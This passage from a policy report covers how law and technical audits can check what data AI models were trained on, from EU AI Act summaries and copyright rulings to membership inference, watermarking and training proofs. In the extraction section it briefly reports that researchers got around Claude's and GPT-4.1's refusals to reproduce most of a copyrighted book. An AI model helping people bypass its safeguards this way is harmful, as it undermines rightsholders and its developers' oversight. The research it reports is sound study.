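- exclude websites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale
- take steps to stop their models from producing infringing copies
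- give rightsholders a contact point for complaints

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The crawling promises apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or commissions. The final Code has no matching promise for datasets collected by others, although an earlier draft would have required signatories to look into them. This is a serious gap because so much training text comes from Common Crawl and its filtered versions.

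There is also no agreed list of opt-outs that developers have to obey. The Commission began consulting on one in December 2025. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) said there was still no agreed standard and proposed that the EU develop one, along with a registry of opt-outs. A registry would help photographers and novelists whose work appears on sites they do not control, provided developers could match copies to the entries. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), written for a technology industry group, opposes mandatory opt-out tools that it calls ineffective and argues that the EU should support international standards instead.

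### What the public summary contains

The Commission published a template for the training summary in July 2025. The level of detail it requires varies by type of source.

| Source | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones | The works they contain |
| Pages it crawled itself | Crawler names, collection dates and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and every individual page |
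| Commercial licences | Whether it has any, and for what kinds of content | Who granted them and at what price |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services | Whose data it used |
| Synthetic data | Models on the market that generated it | What those models learned from |

Small companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. Every developer must also describe how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

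A developer that crawled two million domains would have to list 200,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably find itself on the list, but an illustrator with a small portfolio site probably would not, and could not tell from the site's absence from the list whether the developer had copied it. If the developer had obtained the site through Common Crawl, the summary might mention only Common Crawl.

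The summary gives the amount of data in very broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. Olmo 3's main training phase, at 5.9 trillion tokens, falls into that range, and Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion falls into the open-ended range above. Readers therefore cannot use a summary to estimate how much computation a training run took, even if they know the number of parameters. The Commission can ask for more precise figures in the developer's confidential technical documentation.

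The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets. That is a fair reason for hiding how a developer mixes and filters its data, but a weaker one for withholding most of the domain names. A simple search tool would let a site owner check whether a crawler had visited a particular domain without seeing the rest of the list.

### What readers learn from published summaries

In 2025, Hugging Face used the Commission's format to publish a summary of the training data for SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The company trained the model on public datasets, including filtered versions of Common Crawl. A rightsholder can look up the datasets named in the summary and search them for a website or sentence.

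Apertus, which Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, has a similar summary and is much larger, with up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers applied the robots.txt refusals in place in January 2025 to pages crawled in earlier years, so a site that opted out late could still keep its older pages out of the model. Outsiders can examine how the developers did this because they also released the tools for rebuilding the training data.

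Developers of closed models have published much less useful information. OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements in January 2026 to comply with California's disclosure law. These mainly describe broad categories of data, such as public web pages, data from business partners, material from users and contractors, and synthetic data. A privacy regulator can learn from them that a company trains on some users' conversations and then ask for its legal basis, but a novelist cannot learn from them whether a particular book was in the training data.

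KIberblick reports that Szpunar points rightsholders to the AI Act's summaries to check whether a developer respected their opt-out. The open developers' summaries allow this check only because their training data are also public. With a closed model, rightsholders have to rely on the developer's claim unless technical tests of the model can disprove it.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office checks whether developers keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide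 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office can find a developer's copyright policy inadequate, but it will not decide whether the developer was entitled to copy a particular novel, because the Act's preamble rules out a work-by-work check of training data. The novel's author would have to sue to settle that question. The Act gives a formal right to complain about a model's developer only to businesses that build on the model. Authors may still write to the Office, but it does not owe them the duty it owes those businesses.

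The Office also has few people for the work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Comparing a summary with a developer's logs takes skilled staff, and the same officials may have more urgent safety problems to deal with.

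### Disclosure in California, and other models of permission

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians. Developers must post a general description of their datasets, including where the data came from, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. Developers must also say when they collected the data and whether they bought or licensed it.

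AB 2013 does not give data owners a right to refuse the use of their data for training, and it sets no penalty of its own. California would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. xAI sued, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels speech, but in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law.

The UK, India and Japan start from the question of permission:

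| Country | Mechanism | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Current law permits mining without a licence only for non-commercial research. | Yes, for commercial training in the UK |
| India | A government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025, with royalties based on developers' revenue. | No, under the proposal |
| Japan | Copyright law permits data analysis that does not aim to let people enjoy the work itself, including for profit. | Not by opting out |

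In March 2026, the British government dropped its preference for an opt-out system like the EU's after strong opposition from the creative industries. British law is stricter on paper than European law, though a developer can avoid it by training in another country.

India's proposal would take away copyright owners' power to refuse the use of their work for training. Developers would instead pay a central body, which would distribute the money to the owners. This matters for accountability mainly because developers would have to identify themselves to that body and report their revenue. However, the rate they pay would not depend on the quality of their training data.

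Japan's permission does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Under guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, a developer may lose the permission if it copies material from a site whose robots.txt bars AI crawlers and there are signs that the owner plans to sell the material as a dataset.

### Copies in models and answers

The data-mining permission covers copies made for analysis, but a model may also store and repeat parts of its training data. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 a Munich regional court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court treated creating the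 dataset, training the model and later using it as separate stages. The court found that the mining permission did not cover the memorised lyrics, because keeping them in the finished model no longer served any analysis.

The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers. It ordered the company to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and to pay damages. The judgment was not final when issued because OpenAI could appeal.

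A week earlier, in Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its parameters do not store the pictures it learned from. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it later received permission to appeal the ruling on the model. The two courts applied different laws, and the Munich court also had unusually good evidence of memorisation in the lyrics that ChatGPT produced. If higher courts follow Munich, a copyright owner who can extract a work from a model could ask a court to stop the distribution of the model itself, which would matter most for models that anyone can download.

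Like Company v Google is the first case about generative AI before the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the opinion that Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 3 November 2026. Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles. Szpunar also says that the permission for text and data mining generally covers training.

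The opinion is more favourable to publishers on answers that draw on pages the chatbot fetches when a user asks a question. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, because the law protects only the way the publisher expressed them. The provider may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible for such copying if it is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps against it.

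Advocates General do not bind the Court, although it often agrees with them, and the judges have only begun to deliberate. If they follow the opinion, Google could still summarise the facts of a newspaper's investigation in its own words and keep readers who would otherwise have visited the newspaper's site, the loss publishers complain about most. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain with AI companies, although no competition authority has found that they can. This criticism is persuasive for publishers that get most of their visitors from Google.

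### American fair use and the Anthropic settlement

American law has no specific exception for data mining, so developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that two lower courts had accepted this defence for AI training by July 2025. Both cases were in California, and the judges reasoned quite differently.

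In Bartz v Anthropic, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train Claude. The company had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

Two days later, in Kadrey v Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer on training, but only because the thirteen authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. In an earlier Delaware case, Thomson Reuters v Ross, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against the developer in February 2025, finding that Ross had unfairly copied legal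 summaries to build a competing research tool, which was not generative AI. Ross appealed, and the appeal court heard arguments in December 2025.

Anthropic settled the claims about pirated books for $1.5 billion rather than go to trial. The settlement covers about 482,000 works:

$1.5 billion ÷ 482,000 ≈ $3,100 per work

American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful:

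482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

A jury was unlikely to award so much, but a company facing that risk might prefer to settle even after winning on the question of training. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it trained. It covers only past conduct, does not excuse infringing outputs, and does not bind other courts.

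The case was also an effective form of disclosure. The authors learned about the downloads from documents Anthropic had to hand over, and other writers could then search a list of the books in the settlement. No public summary of training data has given authors such precise information. But a lawsuit on that scale needs lawyers willing to spend years on it and the prospect of very large damages.

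### Data protection as a second route

People may have rights over information about them on a web page even if they don't own the page's copyright. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data even on public websites, so a developer that scrapes names, photographs or medical histories needs a legal basis. Most rely on the basis of "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against the rights of the people concerned.

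Italy's data protection authority was the first to act against a leading chatbot when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training without a proper legal basis, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Ireland's data protection regulator took the social network X to court in 2024, and X agreed to stop training its Grok model on certain European users' posts collected over about three months.

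Regulators and courts have since let some training proceed with safeguards. Meta delayed its plans to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator raised concerns, then resumed in May 2025 with notices and a way to object. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent injunction to stop the training. Such objections work best on a developer's own platform, where the developer knows which posts belong to whom. A person whose name appears on someone else's website may not know which developer copied the page.

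### Orders to delete datasets and models

An order to delete a model is the most severe sanction a regulator can impose over training data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board took the view that an authority may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data and, if lesser measures are not enough, the whole dataset or even the model. It also rejected the assumption that a trained model is always anonymous.

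The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already required companies to delete models in smaller cases. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the models and algorithms built with those pictures. In 2022 Weight Watchers, then called WW, agreed to delete models it had built from children's data collected without their parents' consent. The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use.

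No regulator appears to have ordered a developer to delete a leading generative model. Such an order might destroy an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars because of a small part of the training data, and cut off many innocent users. A court would therefore probably consider whether filters or retraining could solve the problem. If the developer had published the parameters, other people would still have copies. Deletion is a more realistic threat for a dataset or a specialised model.

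A legal duty also has to be enforceable. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photos of faces from the web. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total and ordered it to stop or to delete data. Clearview has no European office and disputes that European law applies to it. An authority in that position needs someone else to act on its order, and a hosting company that does business in Europe is an obvious candidate.

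### Whose interests copyright protects

One objection to all the copyright measures is that they protect people who own works rather than people whom a model harms. A newspaper's right to refuse training does not help someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. A developer could license every page it used and still release a model that helps someone design a weapon. Payment may even make matters worse if only the largest companies can afford it. Szpunar writes in the opinion that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

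In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, Biga (2026) considers the EU's opt-out balanced but wants rights reservations to be standardised and machine-readable so that they work in practice. Easier access to data benefits developers at the owners' expense, and no rule can maximise the benefits to both. Biga adds that controls on training are not necessarily the most effective protection even for owners, because they would keep their rights over a model's output under a much more permissive rule. But those rights may not help an owner if a model has learned from a work without repeating its wording, which is a good reason to keep the opt-out as well.

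The best reply to the objection about the public is that copyright owners have the money and motivation to investigate developers, and others can use what they uncover. The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic established where the company had obtained its books. GEMA's lawsuit showed that ChatGPT could repeat memorised text, which also matters to anyone whose medical records are in the training data. According to the AI Act's preamble, the summaries are meant for everyone with a legitimate interest, and a researcher studying bias can use a list of datasets as easily as a publisher can.

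This is a good defence of disclosure duties, but it does not mean that copyright owners can be relied on to protect the public. They can license their material to a developer with poor safety practices, or settle a lawsuit for money before a trial makes the evidence public.

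## Checking what data a model was trained on

Developers write the training data summaries that the EU requires, and a developer that had used pirated books or ignored opt-outs would have an obvious reason to omit that. Safety rules also rely on self-reporting. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report whether they had trained their most powerful models on biological sequence data, but Heim and colleagues note that it gave no method for checking the answer.

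| Who is checking | What they can examine | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | The model's answers, and sometimes the probabilities behind them | That the model learned from a text, if the text left a strong enough trace |
| A website owner | Its own server logs | That a crawler fetched a page |
| An auditor or court expert | The dataset, the code and saved copies of the model | Whether the dataset contains a work and, with more effort, whether it produced the model |
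| A compute provider | Bills and technical readings | When a training run took place and how large it was |

### Prompting a model to reproduce a text

The simplest outside test is extraction, in which the tester gives the model the opening of a book and asks it to continue. If the output matches the original almost word for word for many pages, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a book four commercial models would reproduce in August and September 2025, counting only long, nearly exact passages. On a plain request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got around their safeguards, after which Claude produced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.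 Harry Potter is an unusually easy case. Most of the researchers' attempts on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% of the text or less.

Results also vary among models with published parameters. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that most of these models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the same Harry Potter book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows that models trained not to recite books can still hold long passages of them, so a model's refusal to recite a book is weak evidence that the book was not in its training data.

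Extraction is the outside test that courts find easiest to understand. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both Californian rulings on fair use, the judges remarked that the writers who sued had not shown the models could reproduce much of their work, whereas the Munich court had lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. But a match does not show where the developer got its copy. A model that learned a novel from a purchased book would produce the same words as one that learned it from a pirate library, and Anthropic's settlement depended on that difference.

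### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It usually starts with the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each successive word. Training lowers the loss on the texts used, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was among them. But simple or widely quoted prose also has a low loss, so the strongest tests train many comparison models, some with the text and some without it, to estimate the loss to expect in each case.

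Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models to find out how well membership inference can identify training texts. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Under ordinary training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 400 times larger, and few outsiders could afford to train even one comparison model of that size.

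Repeating a text in the training data makes it much easier to detect. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, including texts planted a known number of times. The table gives the best result among four tests on passages from little-read books.

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.813 |
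| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 |

Given these figures, a weak result on a large model does not prove that a text was absent. Developers remove duplicates, so the model may train on a text only once. The trace a text leaves also gets weaker as the rest of the dataset grows, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 31 times as many tokens as the Hubble model. The trace can also fade during training. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of a smaller model's training, the finished model had not memorised them. Even two failed tests may be weak evidence that a text was absent, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect it by membership inference.

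Testers can get a clearer result by combining many weak ones. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, succeeded by pooling paragraph scores across whole documents and datasets. This helps a publisher with a hundred thousand articles more than a poet with one collection. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that tests also work markedly better on fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning uses far less data. Methods are still improving. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* reports that a test Brave researchers helped develop nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier ones.

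In court, the most important thing to know about a test is how often it gives a positive result when the developer did not use the disputed text. Better detection would not reveal this rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can work it out for a commercial model without retraining the model on the same data minus the disputed text. Testers often compare the text with articles published after the model's training ended, but those articles also differ in other ways, such as the events they mention.

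Zhang and colleagues also imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" much better than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, Wikipedia articles and fan sites that mention him.

Membership tests are also less reliable when a model was trained on reworded texts. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrased texts and then ran nine membership tests with the originals. Performance fell sharply, and they concluded that such tests are not sufficient evidence on their own. Developers may reword texts without intending to hide anything. Nvidia and others already rephrase trillions of tokens of web text to improve their training data.

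### Planting a mark in advance

A publisher that prepares before the crawler arrives can obtain much stronger evidence. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, the publisher generates a random nine-digit number and puts it in a part of its pages that readers do not see.

After a developer releases a model, the publisher draws 999 more numbers in the same way and measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never learned from the marked pages, the real number is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss:

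chance of first place by luck = 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%

chance of a place in the top ten by luck = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

The publisher can therefore tell a judge exactly how likely a false accusation is. The calculation holds only if the publisher chose the number at random and the number did not influence anything else in the training data. If another website copied the pages along with the number, a positive result would show that the model learned from some copy of the pages, but not that the developer crawled the publisher's site.

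The model may still not memorize the mark. The Hubble results suggest that the mark would have to appear dozens of times, and probably more in a larger dataset. A developer's cleaning software might also remove hidden text, and many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the loss. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by planting passages about an invented person or thing, then asking the model questions about it. The planted facts survived further training. Facts should also survive paraphrasing better than a number would, because Wei and colleagues could still retrieve personal details from a model trained only on reworded biographies. Newspapers could hardly use this method, however, because they would have to publish invented facts.

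A watermark spreads the signal over the whole text. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), the owner uses a secret key to reword a dataset slightly before publishing it, then looks for the resulting statistical pattern in a suspect model's answers. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a guaranteed limit on false accusations. Both papers demonstrate detection after fine-tuning, where the marked text can be a large share of the data. Zhang and colleagues cite detection when only 5% of the training text is watermarked, but few publishers could supply that much of a main training corpus; Wikipedia made up 0.04% of Olmo 3's.

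Watermarks may be more useful against distillation. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) finds that fine-tuning a model on another model's watermarked answers leaves traces that the watermark's owner can reliably detect. An American developer could watermark its model's answers and later test a competitor's model for those traces.

None of these marks helps with pages that developers copied before the owner added it.

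### Inspecting logs, datasets and documents

A website's server log records the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the name the visiting software gave. It can show that OpenAI's crawler fetched an article on a certain day, but not that OpenAI trained on the article. If Common Crawl fetched it, the log does not show which developers later downloaded Common Crawl's archive.

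The developer's own records can help show what data a model was trained on. A dataset manifest lists every file with its source and date of collection, and usually includes a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, so an auditor can use hashes to confirm that the files on the developer's servers are the ones in the manifest. Hashes are much less useful for finding a particular article, because the developer will probably have removed menus and advertisements, which changes the hash. To find an article, the auditor needs web addresses or the text itself.

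Courts can order a developer to hand over such material. Ertan and colleagues point out that the ruling on Anthropic's books relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical test of the model. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on computers OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the results, apparently by accident. Inspection gives better evidence than any outside test, but it is slow and expensive, and the developer runs the machines.

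### Proving that a run used a stated dataset

Even an inspector who has read every file has to trust that the developer trained the model on those files and no others. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer convinces an auditor that a stated dataset produced a particular model. Their version works as follows:

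1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into one number. This number determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, so the developer cannot easily invent a matching dataset afterwards.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, as most do anyway.
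3. The auditor measures the loss of each saved copy on a sample of the data. A model fits the data it has just processed unusually well, and the effect then fades. If the developer really used the stated data in the stated order, the best fit should move through the dataset in step with the saved copies.
4. The auditor repeats the training between any two copies that look suspicious and compares the results.

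The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting the repeated stretches in the last step. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be:

0.013 × (3.8 × 10^25) ≈ 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about twice the main training phase of the smaller Olmo 3 model, and a government or a large auditor could afford it. But Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with only 124 million parameters, and the largest model they examined had a billion. Developers also now use reinforcement learning heavily, which the method doesn't cover because nobody knows the data in advance.

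The most serious weakness is that a developer can add a small amount of undeclared data without detection. A novel of 150,000 tokens is about a hundred-millionth of Llama's training text, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. It is better suited to finding a large undeclared source, such as a big collection of code.

The auditor must also see the data and the model, which developers guard closely. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes giving the auditor only hashes and running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage.

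A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about secret data without revealing it, could in principle remove the need for trust. It is still far too slow for a full training run. According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning, on one example, took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, 10,000 such steps would take:

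10,000 × 249 seconds ≈ 29 days

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a finished model so that it cannot switch to another one. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This certifies how the model behaves, not what it learned from, but it could make a planted mark easier to use because a developer could prove its model's loss on the publisher's real number and the alternatives without handing over the model.

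### Confidential computing

Protected hardware is a more practical way to keep the data secret. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that a compute provider could not check a customer's training data without access to it. They hoped confidential computing might eventually change this, but noted that nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, a step called attestation. A regulator who checks the signature knows which program is running. If that program hashes the dataset, trains the model and signs a report of both, the regulator can learn which dataset went into the run without seeing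 its contents. The program could also search the dataset for a list of forbidden works and report only whether it found any.

The hardware has improved since 2024. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects data in the processor, the AI chips and the links between them. But the data it lists, such as prompts and generated tokens, come from serving a model rather than training one, and a leading training run involves thousands of chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting everything that enters and leaves the protected area can still slow computation substantially, especially in training that moves a lot of data.

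*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also describes full-scale training inside protected hardware as often impractical. It proposes a less demanding arrangement in which ordinary AI chips do the heavy computation and a small protected processor repeats random samples of it to check the results. Like any spot check, this is more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single altered step.

Even with a perfect attestation, someone would still have to judge the dataset. A hash identifies a collection of files but doesn't show whether the developer had permission to use them. The regulator also has to know which parameters the run started from, because a developer could train a model on pirated books elsewhere, then load it into the protected hardware and finish training on licensed text.

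### Combining data records with records of computation

A compute provider's records cannot identify a dataset, but they can expose a false description of one. Compute accounting put Llama 3.1 405B's training run at about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who also knows the number of parameters can estimate how much text the run processed:

training tokens ≈ computation ÷ (6 × parameters)

(3.9 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 16 trillion

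If the developer had listed datasets containing only 5 trillion tokens, it would have to explain the other 11 trillion. It might have trained on the same text several times, or the compute provider might have counted experiments as part of the run. The developer might also have used data that it did not declare.

Dates also help establish what data a model could have been trained on. If the provider's records show that a run ended in March, the run cannot have included a page that first appeared in June. The developer could have used a page that a crawler fetched in January, so an investigator would have reason to ask for the manifest.

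A compute provider's records can't show whether training text was licensed or pirated, because sixteen trillion tokens of either would produce much the same bill and power readings. A regulator could make the two kinds of record more useful by requiring developers to deposit a hash of the dataset manifest before a large run begins. The manifest could stay secret unless a court ordered the developer to produce it. The court could then check it against the hash and compare its size and dates with the provider's records. The deposit would cost almost nothing and need no new hardware. It would not prove that the developer had used only the listed data, but it would expose any change made to the list after someone sued.

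## Applying online hosting rules and network blocking to AI

When an auditor or researcher finds illegal material in a dataset or a model, someone has to remove it. European and American law already provides a procedure for this, written for companies that store other people's web pages, photographs and videos. The procedure works acceptably for datasets, less well for models and badly for a chatbot's answers. Governments can also block a service whose operator ignores them, and several have blocked chatbots since 2025. A block can pressure a company that wants to operate in the country, but determined users get around it, and it may also cut off unrelated websites.

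### The bargain with conduits, caches and hosts

In the 1990s internet companies faced lawsuits over material that they had carried or stored for other people. Lawmakers feared that the companies would respond by refusing anything doubtful. An American copyright law of 1998 and an EU directive of 2000 therefore offered them protection from liability on certain conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), fully in force since February 2024, keeps this bargain for three kinds of service:

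- A **conduit**, such as an internet provider, only passes data along. The law protects it as long as it does not choose the recipients or alter the data.
- A **cache** keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, as a content delivery network does. It must delete a copy once it learns that the original has gone.
- A **host** stores what its customers upload. It keeps its protection until it learns of illegal material, and after that only if it removes the material promptly.

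The rule for hosts is called notice-and-takedown. EU governments may not make any of these services monitor everything that passes through them, but a host that searches for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection.

The DSA adds duties that depend on a service's role and size. Every host must let people report illegal content and give uploaders reasons when it removes something. Unless they are small businesses, hosts must also publish regular reports on what they removed, and online platforms, which are hosts that also distribute material to the public, must hear appeals. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, pay for an independent audit every year and give researchers access to data.

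These duties suit some AI services better than others.

| Duty | Dataset host | Model repository | Cloud host | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove illegal items after a notice | Fits files, but not lists of links | Fits models made for an illegal purpose, but not general ones | Hard to apply to one item in a customer's private system | Poor fit, because nobody uploaded the answer |
| Give reasons and hear appeals | Fits | Fits | Reasons only, since most clouds are not platforms | Fits suspended accounts |
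| Publish removal figures | Fits | Figures miss copies made before removal | Fits | Figures reveal little about answers |
| Assess risks and pay for audits | Audience usually too small | Only above 45 million EU users | Not required | Good fit for a large service |

Hosting rules are awkward to apply to cloud providers because a provider normally cannot read its customers' data. If it receives a notice about one file, its only practical response may be to suspend the customer's whole account, which risks harming bystanders.

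### The abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the 5.85 billion image links in LAION-5B, the dataset at issue in the Kneschke case, led to photographs of child sexual abuse. Because Thiel could not lawfully collect such images to examine them, he used LAION's safety scores to pick out suspicious entries, then had the images checked with PhotoDNA, a system that recognises known abuse images by their digital fingerprints. Child protection specialists in Canada helped confirm the matches.

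Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. That is a tiny share:

5.85 billion ÷ 3,226 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

Someone browsing the dataset would probably not have come across one of these images, let alone reported it. Notice-and-takedown relies on people seeing the content they complain about, which is much less likely for an entry in a training dataset than for a popular video. Checking the dataset against lists of known images would have worked much better, and LAION could have arranged this before publication.

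LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. To make it, LAION compared the old dataset with lists from child protection organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead already. It also published the information others needed to clean their own copies, though nobody was required to use it.

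Deleting a link does not delete the photograph, which stays online until the website's host removes it. Nor does it change models already trained on the image. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, was among the ten most downloaded models on the repository Hugging Face in August 2023. Thiel recommended withdrawing models of this family that lacked safeguards. Eight months later, in August 2024, the company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users' copies remained.

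### A model as content and as a tool

Gorwa and Veale argue that models pose a difficulty because they both contain content and serve as tools. A model may have memorised text or images that someone can extract, and people can use it for purposes its maker never intended.

One argument is that a model that has memorised content is like a compressed file. If everyone knows how to unpack a file, the law should treat it like the material inside, since otherwise people could share illegal material just by compressing it first. A repository could then be liable like any other host if it learned that a simple prompt would retrieve illegal text from a model and did nothing. British law on child abuse images may already go this far, because it covers data that can be converted into such an image.

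Information that a model assembles from several sources is harder to judge. A model might combine a person's professional biography with old posts from a dating site and reveal something that no single page did. Gorwa and Veale note that European data protection law could apply, but a repository would struggle to find the problem by inspecting the model or even its training data.

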